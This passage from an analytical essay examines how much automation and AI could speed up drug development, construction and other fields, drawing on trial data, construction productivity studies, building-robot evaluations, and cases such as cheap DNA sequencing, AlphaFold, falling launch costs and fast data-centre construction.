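In a randomised trial published in 2025, Unlu and colleagues tested whether AI that read medical records could help staff find patients for a heart failure study. With the AI, 35 patients enrolled, compared with 19 without it. Good organisation can also speed up trials without AI. The British RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient in March 2020 and announced in June that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths from Covid-19. It was this fast because hospitals across the country took part, many of them had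 large numbers of Covid-19 patients, and the trial only had to count deaths within 28 days. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia could copy this organisation but would still need years to observe the outcome.

### Choosing better drugs

Better thinking might also help companies choose drugs that are more likely to work. According to BIO, 7.9% of drugs that enter Phase I win approval, so companies test about 13 for each success. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs succeeded in Phase I, compared with a usual rate of about 52%. In Phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded, compared with a usual rate of about 29%.

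If these rates held up and the later stages stayed the same, about 18% of the drugs would win approval, and companies would need to test only five or six for each approval. The Phase I result is encouraging, but Phase I mainly tests safety. The Phase II sample is too small to rely on. If the true success rate were still 29%, a group of ten drugs would have four or more successes about a third of the time.

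A higher success rate would produce more drugs for the same money, which could help reverse the long decline in new drugs per dollar of research. Each successful drug would still spend just as long in trials, but patients might get a treatment sooner if fewer companies had to start again after a failure.

Recent trials of individual drugs are mixed:

- **Rentosertib.** Xu and colleagues (2025) tested Insilico's drug in 71 patients. The 18 who took the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average after 12 weeks, while the 17 on a placebo lost 20 millilitres. This is a promising result from a very small group, and lung capacity is a surrogate for survival.
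- **REC-994.** The company Recursion used AI to identify this existing compound as a possible treatment for a disease of blood vessels in the brain. Scans after a year suggested that it might help, but longer observation did not confirm this, and Recursion dropped it in May 2025.
- **Zasocitinib.** Chemists found this psoriasis drug with the help of physical simulations and machine learning. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, announced that it had succeeded in two Phase III trials. The main measurements came after 16 weeks of treatment, but the trials had started about two years earlier.

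Robots could do little to shorten most of these delays. They can prepare samples, run laboratory tests and make the drug, but finding patients and then observing them takes up most of a trial. A company can also build a factory while the final trials are running, so faster construction would often not get the drug to patients any sooner.

If discovery were instant and every trial took half as long, a new drug would take 6.9 years instead of 16. Trials would take 4.6 of those years, regulatory review 1.3 and preclinical work one. Robots could only partly shorten the preclinical work, because some animal studies have to run for months to reveal side effects that develop slowly.

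## Construction productivity and the record of building robots

Construction looks like a better target for robots than medicine because much of the work is manual and few steps have to wait for biological processes. But builders have bought machines for decades without getting much more done per worker. In *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2022) calculated that value added per worker in American construction, adjusted for inflation, was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Value added is what firms earn beyond the cost of the materials and services they buy. Capital per worker grew slightly faster in construction than in the wider economy, so a lack of equipment doesn't explain the fall.

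### How flat is construction productivity?

Longer records look similar. Potter (2025), in *Labor Productivity in Construction*, cites McKinsey estimates that value added per hour in American construction rose only 1.1-fold between 1947 and 2010, compared with 8.6-fold in manufacturing and 16.1-fold in farming. Crews needed about 85 hours of labour to build 100 square feet of house in 1962, and modern estimating guides put the figure at about 86.5. Goolsbee and Syverson found a similar gap across 29 countries, where output per construction worker grew by an average of 0.4% a year from 1996 to 2019, compared with 1.6% for their economies as a whole.

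Economists disagree about how much of the American decline is real. They calculate labour productivity as

(value added in dollars ÷ price index) ÷ number of workers

and most of the dispute is about the price index. Since 1970 the official index for construction has risen 5.47% a year, and the index for the whole economy 3.37%. Over fifty years, that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 2.7. With the general index, the 40% fall becomes a rise of roughly 60%, which is close to the growth in the rest of the economy.

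The general index covers everything from food to computers, so it may not be the right one for buildings. But the construction index could also be wrong if it counts improvements in buildings as price increases. Garcia and Molloy (2023), in *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*, looked for improvements that the index misses, such as better insulation. They found a bias, but it was too small to change the conclusion that productivity growth has been weak. Yeh (2025), in *Five Decades of Decline*, reports Garcia and Molloy's highest estimate of the bias as half a percentage point a year. Over fifty years, that would compound to 28%, enough to turn a large fall in productivity into a small one, but not enough to bring construction close to the growth in manufacturing.

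Measuring output by counting houses avoids the need for the price index. Goolsbee and Syverson found that American builders completed 2.63 single-family houses a year per employee in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. Houses got bigger, so floor area per employee rose, but only by about 0.5% a year, a quarter of the economy's rate of productivity growth. There is therefore strong evidence that construction productivity grew very slowly, but much weaker evidence that it fell by 40%.

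### Why building sites are hard to automate

Potter first points to the variety of building sites, which differ in slope, soil, climate and utility connections. The United States also has around 20,000 local authorities that issue permits, each with its own requirements. Volumes are also small. Americans buy about 15 million cars and 100 million smartphones a year, but builders complete only about a million single-family houses, and most other types of building are much rarer. There may therefore be too little identical work for a machine that does one task very well to pay for itself.

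Many trades share each site. Subcontractors work from drawings that leave a lot undefined, and rely on conventions that everybody already knows. A contractor who introduces a new method has to pay for extra design work and training, and risks a large overrun if the method doesn't fit what the other trades are doing. Sometimes a trade has reasons to resist a new method. Plumbers' unions, for example, have lobbied against plastic pipe because it is easier for other people to install.

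These difficulties are real, but most of them are old, and construction has not always stagnated. D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2026), in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, found that the number of homes built per American construction worker was flat from 1900 to 1940, boomed after the Second World War, and fell sharply after 1970. Building sites also varied during the postwar boom. D'Amico and colleagues blame local land-use rules, which limit the size of projects and so keep construction companies small. A company that builds ten houses a year has little reason to invest in better building methods. Yeh reports an estimate by D'Amico and colleagues that construction productivity could be 60% higher if construction companies were as large as those in manufacturing.

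Garcia and Molloy found that productivity in house building fell most where permits take longest, which fits the view that rules caused the decline. But building in crowded cities could cause both slow permits and low productivity, so the finding doesn't prove it.

Better technology has helped construction less than one might expect. Goldman Sachs estimates that technological change has added 0.8 percentage points a year to construction productivity since 1965, compared with 1 to 1.3 points in other industries. The gap is modest, which suggests that something else cancelled out most of the gains. Potter notes that drywall, power tools and ready-made roof trusses all saved labour, yet building costs kept rising at least as fast as inflation. Robots could likewise save labour without making buildings cheaper than they are now, if regulation and overheads continue to grow.

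### The disappointing history of factory-built housing

Moving construction indoors should solve several of these problems, but Potter concludes that the many attempts to build houses this way have generally not brought large gains in efficiency. A factory keeps out the weather, and its machines can repeat the same job all day. Solar modules became cheap through this kind of production.

Transport is one reason housing factories can't reach the volumes of car plants. A finished room is mostly air, unlike solar panels, which stack flat in a shipping container, so a housing factory can usually serve only customers within about a day's drive. Even American mobile homes, which are fairly standard, come from dozens of factories that each supply a small region.

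Building houses in a factory also creates work that a normal site doesn't have. Engineers must divide the house into pieces that fit on a lorry and strengthen each piece to survive the journey, and a crew must then join the pieces together. Suppose a house costs £200,000 to build and half of that is labour. A factory that needs a fifth less labour saves £20,000, but if transport, stronger frames and connectors add 10% to the cost of the house, they cancel the saving.

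Prefabrication has disappointed mainly on cost. A factory can make the rooms while a crew lays the foundations, which may shorten the schedule even if the house costs the same. That may be reason enough to use prefabricated parts for an urgently needed power station or laboratory, although the modules at Vogtle show that joining them can use up the time saved.

### What robots have achieved, task by task

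In a BuiltWorlds survey reported by the trade magazine Contractor, 79% of contractors said they used robots in 2026, up from 29% in 2025. But 32% had tested them on at least one project, which may mean a single trial, and firms that answer a survey about robots may be unusually interested in them. Many of the machines also don't build anything. Cynthia Brosque, who teaches construction robotics at Stanford, said in Sukel's 2025 article in the magazine Civil Engineering that many of today's robots only record how work is progressing.

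Layout printing is one of the better-established uses of building robots. Before crews put up walls, someone has to mark the plan on the floor, traditionally with tape measures and chalk lines. Caputo, Ammar and Johnson (2024), in *Assessment of Traditional and Robotic Approaches to Interior Construction Layout*, timed an HP printing robot against people in a 9-square-metre test area, with three trials each.

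| | By hand | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | 8 min 8 s | 15 min 28 s |
| Marking the floor | 26 min 59 s | 23 min 29 s |
| Total, including a short wait for the robot | 35 min 7 s | 39 min 16 s |

The robot would do better on a larger floor, because it has to be set up only once. If marking time grows in proportion to area, the robot is faster than people above about 20 square metres, but never by more than 15%. It saves more labour than time, since marking by hand took two workers and one person can operate the robot. Dusty Robotics, which sells a rival machine, claims in *The Construction Robot That Prints Your Model on the Floor* that its robots have printed more than 300 million square feet in over 1,000 buildings. If accurate, that figure shows commercial demand, but it doesn't show how much time customers saved.

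Drilling robots have a similar record. Hilti's Jaibot drills holes in concrete ceilings for hanging pipes and ducts. For a health centre in Phoenix with 10,000 such holes, evaluators working with Hilti and the contractor estimated that the robot could drill 500 a day, compared with 300 for three human crews combined. It would cut drilling labour from 1,840 hours to 437. But renting it cost $15,000 a month, so the whole job would have cost about 6% more than drilling by hand. The contractor could instead have put fixings in place before pouring the concrete. With a well-coordinated digital plan, that would have left only about 5% of the holes to drill, so better planning could have saved more work than the robot.

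The best field results come from tying rebar, the steel bars that reinforce concrete. Workers bend over the bars and wire them together where they cross. TyBot, a machine made by Advanced Construction Robotics, does this on bridge decks. Equipment World's *TyBot 3.0* reports the company's claim of 1,200 ties an hour, compared with 150 to 250 for a worker. The company says contractors have used it on more than 65 American projects. On a bridge in Wisconsin, it made 17,823 ties in two shifts, according to Construction Dive. If each shift lasted eight hours, it made about 1,100 ties an hour, which is close to the advertised rate and about as many as four to seven workers would make.

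The savings on a whole job are smaller. ForConstructionPros reports that on the Koppel Bridge in Pennsylvania, where TyBot worked on two of the four spans, the contractor's data showed 34% fewer personnel hours for the main tying work. People still had to place the bars, and they focused on staying ahead of the robot. On a bridge in Louisiana, evaluators expected TyBot to be busy only one or two days a week, because the schedule allowed a week for each span. A human crew of six would tie bars about as fast as one robot, so the machine reduces wages and back strain more than it shortens the schedule. Public agencies have started using TyBot too. The Texas Department of Transportation has it working around Odessa, according to AASHTO Journal's *TxDOT Using Robots to Handle Infrastructure Tasks*.

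The MULE, a commercial masonry machine made by Construction Robotics, carries the weight of heavy blocks while a mason guides them into place. The company says this protects workers and raises productivity, but Sukel's article includes no measured times. Masons may well have longer careers if they lift less, which would matter in a trade that is short of workers, but they won't necessarily build walls faster.

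Earthmoving has recently gone further towards full autonomy. Bedrock Robotics says its excavators now dig without an operator on infrastructure projects for the contractors Sundt and Zachry (Obando, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites*). The company adds its equipment to existing machines, so contractors need not buy new excavators. Thibault (2026), in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*, describes this as a change for an industry where small machines for repetitive tasks had been the most successful.

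Automating an excavator doesn't make its engine or shovel stronger, so most of the gain would come from longer hours or fewer workers, and neither is guaranteed. In an earlier evaluation on a housing project in Lima, a self-driving loader from another company, SafeAI, ran at 11 kilometres an hour for safety, while human drivers usually went at 20. Each machine still needed its own remote operator, and the work cost 13% more than with a driver. If one person could supervise five machines, the labour cost per machine would fall by 80%, even if each machine worked no faster.

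Solar farms should suit robots well because the ground is open and crews repeat the same few steps thousands of times. Brosque names solar farms and earthmoving as good places to start, because foundations and other obstacles make a site much harder for robots. The most relevant numbers are for surveying rather than mounting panels. Civ Robotics makes robots that mark positions on the ground, an idea it first developed for large energy projects such as solar farms. At a swimming centre in Copenhagen, evaluators estimated 5.5 hours for marking 600 points with the robot and 57 hours with two surveyors. However, faster installation would do little to speed up American solar projects that spend years waiting for a grid connection.

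Across these tasks, the robots save labour more reliably than they save time. Most automate one step and then wait for people to finish the steps before and after it.

### Humanoid robots on building sites

A general-purpose robot could avoid some of this waiting by moving from one task to the next. Humanoids are attractive because stairs, scaffolding and tools already fit the human body, but few work on building sites yet. *Perception-and-action system for humanoid robot task execution in construction* (2026) says that none do, although the British contractor Tilbury Douglas introduced one in April to walk around scanning the site and help compile progress reports, according to Tech Digest's *Tilbury Douglas deploys first humanoid robot on live construction site* (2026). The company expects it to save 40 hours of work a month. Shimizu, one of Japan's largest contractors, is running field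 trials of AI-controlled humanoids, according to Quirke's *Japan’s Shimizu tests humanoid AI robots on site* (2026).

The most informative test involved manual work. Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction*, put a Unitree G1 humanoid on an active building site and had people control it remotely with a virtual reality headset and foot pedals. Two operators each tried two tasks ten times. Picking up a tool, carrying it about four metres and putting it in a bin took the robot 72 seconds on average, 18 times as long as the 4 seconds a person took. Painting a sheet of paper with a roller took it 149 seconds, compared with 47 for a person, and it failed one time in five, mostly because it couldn't hold the roller securely. Its motors also overheated in long sessions.

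Some of this slowness comes from the remote control, since the operator with more virtual reality experience was faster at both tasks. The trial therefore doesn't measure how fast an autonomous humanoid could be. The results show that a humanoid can complete simple jobs on a real site but is still far from replacing a labourer.

Slow robots could still be worth using if they were cheap enough. The blog post *How to Build a House in One Day* (2023) suggests that humanoids might eventually cost a few dollars an hour. At $3 an hour, a robot that takes three times as long as a person would cost $9 for each hour of human work it replaces, well below the average wage of $22.29 an hour that Caputo and colleagues give for construction labourers in Virginia in 2022. A robot that takes 18 times as long would cost $54, more than twice that wage. Remote control would add the operator's wage to the cost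 of either robot.

### How much cheaper and faster a project could get

Even very good robots can save only the money that a project spends on the work they take over. If L is the share of the project's cost that goes on site labour, a is the fraction of that labour robots replace, and r is their cost relative to people, the saving is

L · a · (1 − r)

If site labour is 35% of the cost, and robots do half of it at a fifth of the price, the saving is 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 14%. If they do all of it at that price, the saving is 28%. The saving couldn't exceed 35% even if the robots were free.

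The labour share varies between projects. Goolsbee and Syverson put labour at 41.9% of the construction industry's revenue in recent years, and Potter puts it at about half the cost of building a house.

| Labour's share of cost | Robots do half the labour | Robots do all the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 14% cheaper | 28% cheaper |
| 42% | 17% cheaper | 34% cheaper |
| 50% | 20% cheaper | 40% cheaper |

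Buyers would see a smaller difference, because construction makes up only about 60% of the price of a new American house. A house that is 20% cheaper to build would sell for about 12% less, if land, profits and other costs stayed the same.

The effect on project time has to be calculated separately. A hypothetical factory needs 12 months for permits, 20 months of site work and 4 months of testing, in that order. The owner orders a large machine when the permits arrive, and testing can't start without it. If robots did half of the site work five times faster, the site work would take 12 months instead of 20. If they did all of it at that speed, it would take 4 months.

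| Delivery time for the machine | Human crews | Robots do half the site work | Robots do all the site work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 36 months | 28 months | 26 months |
| 18 months | 36 months | 34 months | 34 months |
| 24 months | 40 months | 40 months | 40 months |

Robots that do half the work shorten the project by 22% if the machine arrives quickly. If it takes two years to arrive, the robots make the project cheaper but no shorter. The owner could order the machine before getting the permits, but would have to pay for it even if the authorities refused permission. Even if delivery caused no delay, the project would take at least 16 months, with 12 for permits and 4 for testing.

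### Robots that could do any job

Both calculations assume that robots change only the work on site, and that the building and its materials stay the same. People who expect much larger gains reject this assumption. They argue that a robot able to do any manual job would also work in quarries, steel mills and machine factories, and that much of what a builder pays for materials and equipment covers the labour of making them.

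The arithmetic partly supports them. Goolsbee and Syverson put labour's historical share of income at roughly two thirds. If that also holds for the 65% of project cost that isn't site labour, wages account for another 43% of the cost, bringing the total for labour to 78%. Robots that replaced half of all this labour at a fifth of the price would make the project 31% cheaper, compared with 14% if they replaced half of the site labour alone. Replacing all of the labour would save 63%, compared with 28% for all of the site labour.

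These estimates are probably too high for ordinary buildings. Potter notes that large, efficient factories already make lumber, drywall and concrete, and that few manufactured things are cheaper by weight. Labour is likely to be a smaller part of their price, and energy, raw materials and the factories themselves a larger part. A turbine or a particle detector, which needs a lot of skilled work, might benefit more. The larger savings would also come only after robots had spread through the supply chain, not with the first robot crews on building sites.

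Robots could also build faster by working longer hours. A crew that works 40 hours a week leaves the site empty for the other 128, so robots working nonstop at the same pace could do about four times as much. *How to Build a House in One Day* estimates that a modern house takes 1,500 to 5,000 hours of labour. If they could do every task without getting in each other's way, a hundred robots working as fast as people could supply that in 15 to 50 hours. At a third of that speed, they would need two to six days.

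The post describes a competition in which workers built an ordinary wooden house, without prefabricated parts, in under three hours. A team of professionals spent months planning it, and many of the workers spent most of the time waiting for their turn. Builders normally work slowly because leaving a house unfinished until the plumber arrives is cheaper than paying fifty plumbers to stand by. Robots that could switch from carpentry to plumbing would remove that trade-off. This is the best reason to think that general-purpose robots could save far more time than today's single-task machines.

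Permits and inspections would then account for most of the schedule. The post suggests inspectors could keep up, because if each house took a day instead of many months, far fewer sites would be active at once and a city could assign an inspector to each crew. It also predicts that builders with idle robots would push hard for faster permits. Some places would probably speed up their permits, and construction might move there. Others already have slow permits despite housing shortages, so pressure from builders alone may not be enough.

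Robots might also build things that no human crew could. They could place every steel bar at a different angle to match the load it carries, a layout too complex for a crew to read from a drawing, or assemble equipment in spaces that are too hot or narrow for people or lack breathable air. If such a design used a fifth less material in a building where materials are half the cost, it would save another 10% of the total cost. But many American building codes specify how to build instead of what the building must withstand. Potter reports that tall timber buildings took more than a decade to enter the model code, and some states still use versions from 2012 and 2015. Approving an unfamiliar design could therefore take longer than building it with robots.

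So far, robots limit what architects can design. *AI is moving onto the construction site*, published by The Infinite Loop by Nebius, reports that the London company All3 plans to use four-legged robots to assemble factory-made parts for a block of small flats in Koblenz, Germany, from early 2027. All3's software has to keep each building simple enough for the robots. The company claims that its buildings can cost up to 30% less and take as little as half the time. If site labour were 35% of the cost, robots would have to eliminate six sevenths of that labour to save 30%, even if the robots themselves cost nothing. All3 says it will still need some human workers, so much of a 30% saving would have to come from its design software and factories.

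## Past cases in which one bottleneck was removed

Construction has not yet been automated on a large scale, so there is no direct evidence of how much automation would speed up the fields that depend on it. But reading DNA, working out the shapes of proteins, launching cargo into orbit and opening data centres have all become far cheaper or faster. Some of the fields that relied on these steps then grew very quickly, while others hardly changed.

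### Cheap DNA sequencing and expensive drugs

The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to around $500 today, a 190,000-fold drop, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*. The sharpest drop came in 2008 with "next-generation" machines, which read many DNA fragments at once. Other costs then mattered more. Biocompare's *Cutting the Cost of Sequencing* notes that laboratories also have to prepare samples and process raw data.

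Many people hoped that cheap sequencing would lead to more drugs, because genes give clues about which proteins cause a disease. But drug development had been getting less efficient for decades. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend "Eroom's law", which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. The number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had fallen about 80-fold since 1950, halving roughly every nine years, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*.

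Sequencing was one of several tools that improved during the decline. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) quotes the earlier review's list of these improvements. By the end of the 1990s, each chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year as before the 1980s. Testing a collection of molecules against a protein had become ten times cheaper since the mid-1990s. Working out a protein's structure from X-ray data took less than a thousandth of the labour it had needed fifty years earlier.

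Scannell and Bosley's explanation is that these tools let companies run more tests, but what matters most is how well a test predicts a drug's effect in people. A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose a company tests N molecules and develops the one with the highest score. If test scores and real benefits both follow bell curves, the expected benefit of the chosen molecule is

ρ · m(N)

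where ρ is the correlation between score and benefit, and m(N) is the average highest value among N random draws, in standard deviations. For 1,000 molecules m is about 3.24, and for 10,000 it is about 3.85. With a correlation of 0.5, testing ten times as many molecules raises the expected benefit from 1.62 to 1.93. Keeping to 1,000 molecules but using a test with a correlation of 0.6 raises it to 1.94. A slightly better test is therefore worth as much as ten times as many tests.

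The next bottleneck was finding out which molecules work in people, and that still takes years of clinical trials. About three quarters of the cost of developing a drug comes from candidates that fail.

However, Eroom's law is weaker evidence about sequencing than it may seem. Scannell and colleagues published only four years after the sharp fall in sequencing prices in 2008. Given the average durations above, a drug whose discovery began that year would have reached patients around 2024. Their figures are much better evidence about older tools, such as mass testing of molecules.

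*Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) reported that drug approvals per dollar stopped falling around 2010 and then rose modestly. Better genetic evidence may have helped companies choose more promising proteins to target. But companies also turned towards rare diseases and cancers, where trials can be smaller and regulators often accept earlier evidence, so it is hard to tell how much of the recovery came from cheap sequencing. *Cancer medicines* instead dates the turnaround to the targeted cancer drugs of the 1990s. Those drugs may have rescued cancer research, but approvals per dollar across the industry kept falling for another decade.

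Cheap sequencing had a clearer effect on the problem of predicting proteins' shapes, which researchers had failed to solve for half a century. By the early 2020s, public databases held the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins, and AlphaFold used such sequences to make its predictions.

### What AlphaFold changed

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and its folded shape largely determines what it does. Researchers can read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape used to require an experiment that took months or years and could cost $100,000 or more. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), researchers have solved about 130,000 distinct structures this way since the 1970s, less than 0.1% of known proteins.

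AlphaFold 2 suddenly made it much easier to predict a protein's structure. It compares related sequences from many organisms to work out which amino acids end up close together. Google DeepMind released the first 365,000 predictions in July 2021, and a year later the released predictions covered more than 200 million proteins.

Even so, Hill and Stein found that researchers kept solving structures by experiment at the same rate as before. Some may have preferred the work they were trained to do, but the predictions also have gaps. They usually show a protein in its default shape, while a drug designer may need its shape with a particular molecule attached. In one comparison, about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position.

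Experimenters used AlphaFold's predictions to make their own work easier. X-rays scattered by a protein crystal produce a pattern, which is easier to interpret by starting from a similar structure. By early 2024, when earlier experiments had provided no similar structure, more than half of the researchers who used this method and named their starting model were using an AlphaFold prediction.

Hill and Stein measured AlphaFold's effect on later research by comparing two groups among about 547,000 important proteins. Roughly 8% already had a structure from experiments, so AlphaFold added little new information about them. The rest got their first structure from AlphaFold. From 2017 to 2020, the numbers of papers about the two groups changed at similar rates. After the release, research on the newly covered proteins rose by 16–25% relative to those with earlier experimental structures, and by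 35–40% in 2024 alone. The counts exclude papers about the structures themselves.

Because these are relative figures, part of the rise may come from biologists switching from one protein to another. Proteins with already known structures had also attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers each as the newly covered ones, which therefore accounted for only about 40–55% of the research. If all the extra papers were additional work, the 16–25% rise would mean roughly 6–14% more protein research overall. That is a substantial gain from one tool, but very small compared with the fall in the cost of a structure.

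Other things changed in those years too. Hill and Stein left out proteins from the Covid-19 virus to keep the pandemic from distorting the results. They also found that by 2024, papers about newly covered proteins were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which suggests the tool caused at least some of the shift.

Hill and Stein found no clear increase in early drug research on the newly covered proteins within three years, measured by published tests of whether small molecules bind to them. The estimate is imprecise, and companies keep many such tests secret. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) studied AlphaFold's effects separately in *AI in Science*, with support from Google DeepMind. Their organisation's article *AI and science are colliding* describes the effect on patents and clinical work as moderate and mixed, and often similar to that of other recent advances in the field,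 but suggests that five years may be too short to see more.

The next bottleneck is learning what these proteins do and whether they matter in disease. For example, when the biochemist Andrea Pauli studied fertilisation in zebrafish, she knew that a protein on the egg was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's structure for a little-known sperm protein helped her team guess that it formed a group with two others, which they then tested in experiments. They published in 2024, three years after the first predictions came out. A drug company would need similar work on a disease before it had a reason to target a new protein, and would then face years of trials.

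### Cheaper rockets, more satellites and expensive telescopes

Launching a kilogram into low orbit cost about $54,500 on the Space Shuttle and $2,720 on SpaceX's Falcon 9, according to a NASA estimate reported in SlashGear's *How Much Does It Cost To Go To Space?*. This 20-fold fall overstates the change for most customers, because the Shuttle was unusually expensive. *The Crisis in Space Astrophysics and Planetary Science* (Elvis, 2016) gives about $10,000 as the usual price for decades, so Falcon 9 cut that price by a factor of roughly three or four. The University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs set to plummet* describes a study of more than 4,400 launches that found an average of $3,868 per kilogram in 2025.

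Satellite operators responded quickly to lower launch prices. SpaceX flew a used booster for the first time in 2017 and started launching its Starlink internet satellites in 2019. The number of working satellites rose from roughly 1,500 in 2015 to more than 10,000 a decade later, most of them Starlink satellites. The number also grew because electronics had become smaller and lighter, investors had plenty of money for space companies, and SpaceX could launch its own satellites at cost.

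The boom may also have made rockets cheaper. Launch costs fall by 21.2% with each doubling of the total cargo ever launched, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Is space trade the next global transport revolution?*. The same study predicts a price of $1,569 by 2030. Reaching that price through learning alone would take almost four doublings, so companies would have to launch about 13 times as much cargo in five years as in all the years before. The forecast therefore depends on either enormous demand or a much better rocket.

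Large scientific missions have changed much less. NASA's Europa Clipper, a probe on its way to one of Jupiter's moons, cost around $5 billion. Its launch on a SpaceX Falcon Heavy in 2024 cost about $180 million, less than 4% of the total. A free launch would hardly have made the mission cheaper, and it would not have made it quicker, since the probe took nine years to design and build.

NASA had originally planned to use its own much more powerful rocket, which would have gotten the spacecraft to Jupiter in less than three years. Using the Falcon Heavy instead saved a lot of money, but the journey takes five and a half years, so the results will come later.

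Elvis hoped in 2016 that cheap launches and commercial competition would make spacecraft themselves cheaper. The idea is reasonable, because engineers spend a lot of money keeping instruments light, and a lower launch price per kilogram lets them use heavier, simpler parts. Small missions have benefited, since universities can now buy a place for a tiny satellite on a shared rocket. But the largest probes and telescopes still cost billions of dollars. Their next bottleneck is building and testing one-off instruments, and automated construction might help with that more than cheap rockets have.

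### A data centre in sixteen months

In the fourth case, construction itself became faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now called SpaceXAI) built the Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. The computing specialist Glenn Lockwood cites Nvidia's figure that AI training started 19 days after the first rack of computers arrived. xAI released Grok 3, which it had trained there, about five months after Colossus opened.

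Crews started clearing land for Colossus 2, the much larger successor to Colossus, at the end of February 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates from satellite images and company documents that 239 megawatts of computers were running by October and 946 megawatts by June 2026. Bisnow had reported that a gigawatt might be possible three months after the first 200 megawatts, so even this project ran late. It still reached almost a gigawatt in about the time rivals had needed for their earlier, smaller clusters, around 15 months.

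Colossus 2 has cost about $36 billion, almost the same as the two reactors at Vogtle, which took 11 years to build. Much of the money presumably went on chips and servers that factories elsewhere had already made. Crews mostly installed identical racks, cooling units and generators, so the work was more like building a solar farm than a nuclear plant.

xAI also saved time by skipping steps. It put the first Colossus in a disused Electrolux factory, and Colossus 2 also started from an existing building. The company ran gas turbines on site instead of waiting for a full grid connection. For Colossus 2 it placed them just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. Lockwood notes that the Memphis area had already exceeded national air-quality limits for three years before the first generators arrived. These shortcuts saved institutional time, and other people bore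 some of the cost. Robots would not have provided the same saving.

Speed is very valuable in this market. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since the first Colossus opened. At that rate, if a company takes eight months longer to build the same data centre, the largest competing site will be about 2.2 times as big when the centre opens as it would have been without the delay.

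### What limits data centres now

Faster building can bring chips into use sooner, but it cannot increase the number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, by the end of 2025. If installing a chip takes six months, the equivalent of only about 12 million H100s was running. Instant installation would have given a one-time increase of two thirds in running capacity, which could then grow only as fast as factories made chips.

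An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of fast memory, and "advanced packaging", which joins the two. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and memory, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor output. In principle, they could get eight times as many processors by outbidding the makers of phones and other products. Outbidding everyone else for memory and packaging would get them only about 10% more, so any larger increase requires new factories.

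The memory shortage will probably last through 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, a Korean memory maker, and even for the machines that print the chips. That supports Yudkowsky's view that money goes to whatever is slowest. But the response is slow, since demand for AI chips had already surged in 2023.

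Electricity is another constraint. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, as summarised in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), says that planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland need far more power than local grids can supply. It expects shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, including transformers, to continue for years. These constraints have slowed the expansion without stopping it. The combined capacity of the 93 large AI sites that the IEA tracks still grew tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts.

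Newly sold computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The slowdown is consistent with the shortages, although growth would probably have slowed anyway after the rush that followed ChatGPT. Better chip designs have partly made up for the slowdown. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

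Money may be the next limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies would then have to borrow, use savings or raise money from investors to keep building at the same pace.

AI is the clearest case of fast construction speeding up a technology whose development consists mostly of thinking. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power used to train leading AI models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, mainly because companies built larger machines. Algorithms and chips also improved over that period, so construction explains only part of the improvement in models. But without the new data centres, researchers could not have trained models on that scale.

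### Which fields gained most

Two features separate the large gains from the small ones: how much of the total cost or time the improved step had taken up, and how many people were waiting to buy more of the final product. A simple formula combines them. If a step makes up a share q of the cost and becomes k times cheaper, the quantity that people buy changes by a factor of

[1 − q(1 − 1/k)]^(−ε)

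where ε is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. The table shows the result when a step becomes ten times cheaper.

| Step's share of the cost | Weak demand (ε = 0.5) | Strong demand (ε = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.02 times as much | 1.08 times as much |
| 50% | 1.35 times as much | 3.3 times as much |

Rockets are the best evidence for this pattern, because the same fall in launch prices affected two kinds of customer. Launch is a large part of the cost of a small mass-produced satellite but a tiny part of the cost of a large probe. Millions of people also wanted better internet access, whereas cheaper rockets do not increase NASA's science budget. The comparison is imperfect because Starlink's owner also makes the rockets, but that can hardly explain why probes remained so expensive.

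AI companies already had customers, money and models to train, so every month of data centre construction delayed work that was ready to start. AlphaFold removed nearly all the cost of obtaining a rough protein structure, but a structure is only a small part of what a company needs to develop a drug. Basic researchers needed less additional knowledge, and they responded to AlphaFold sooner than drug companies did.

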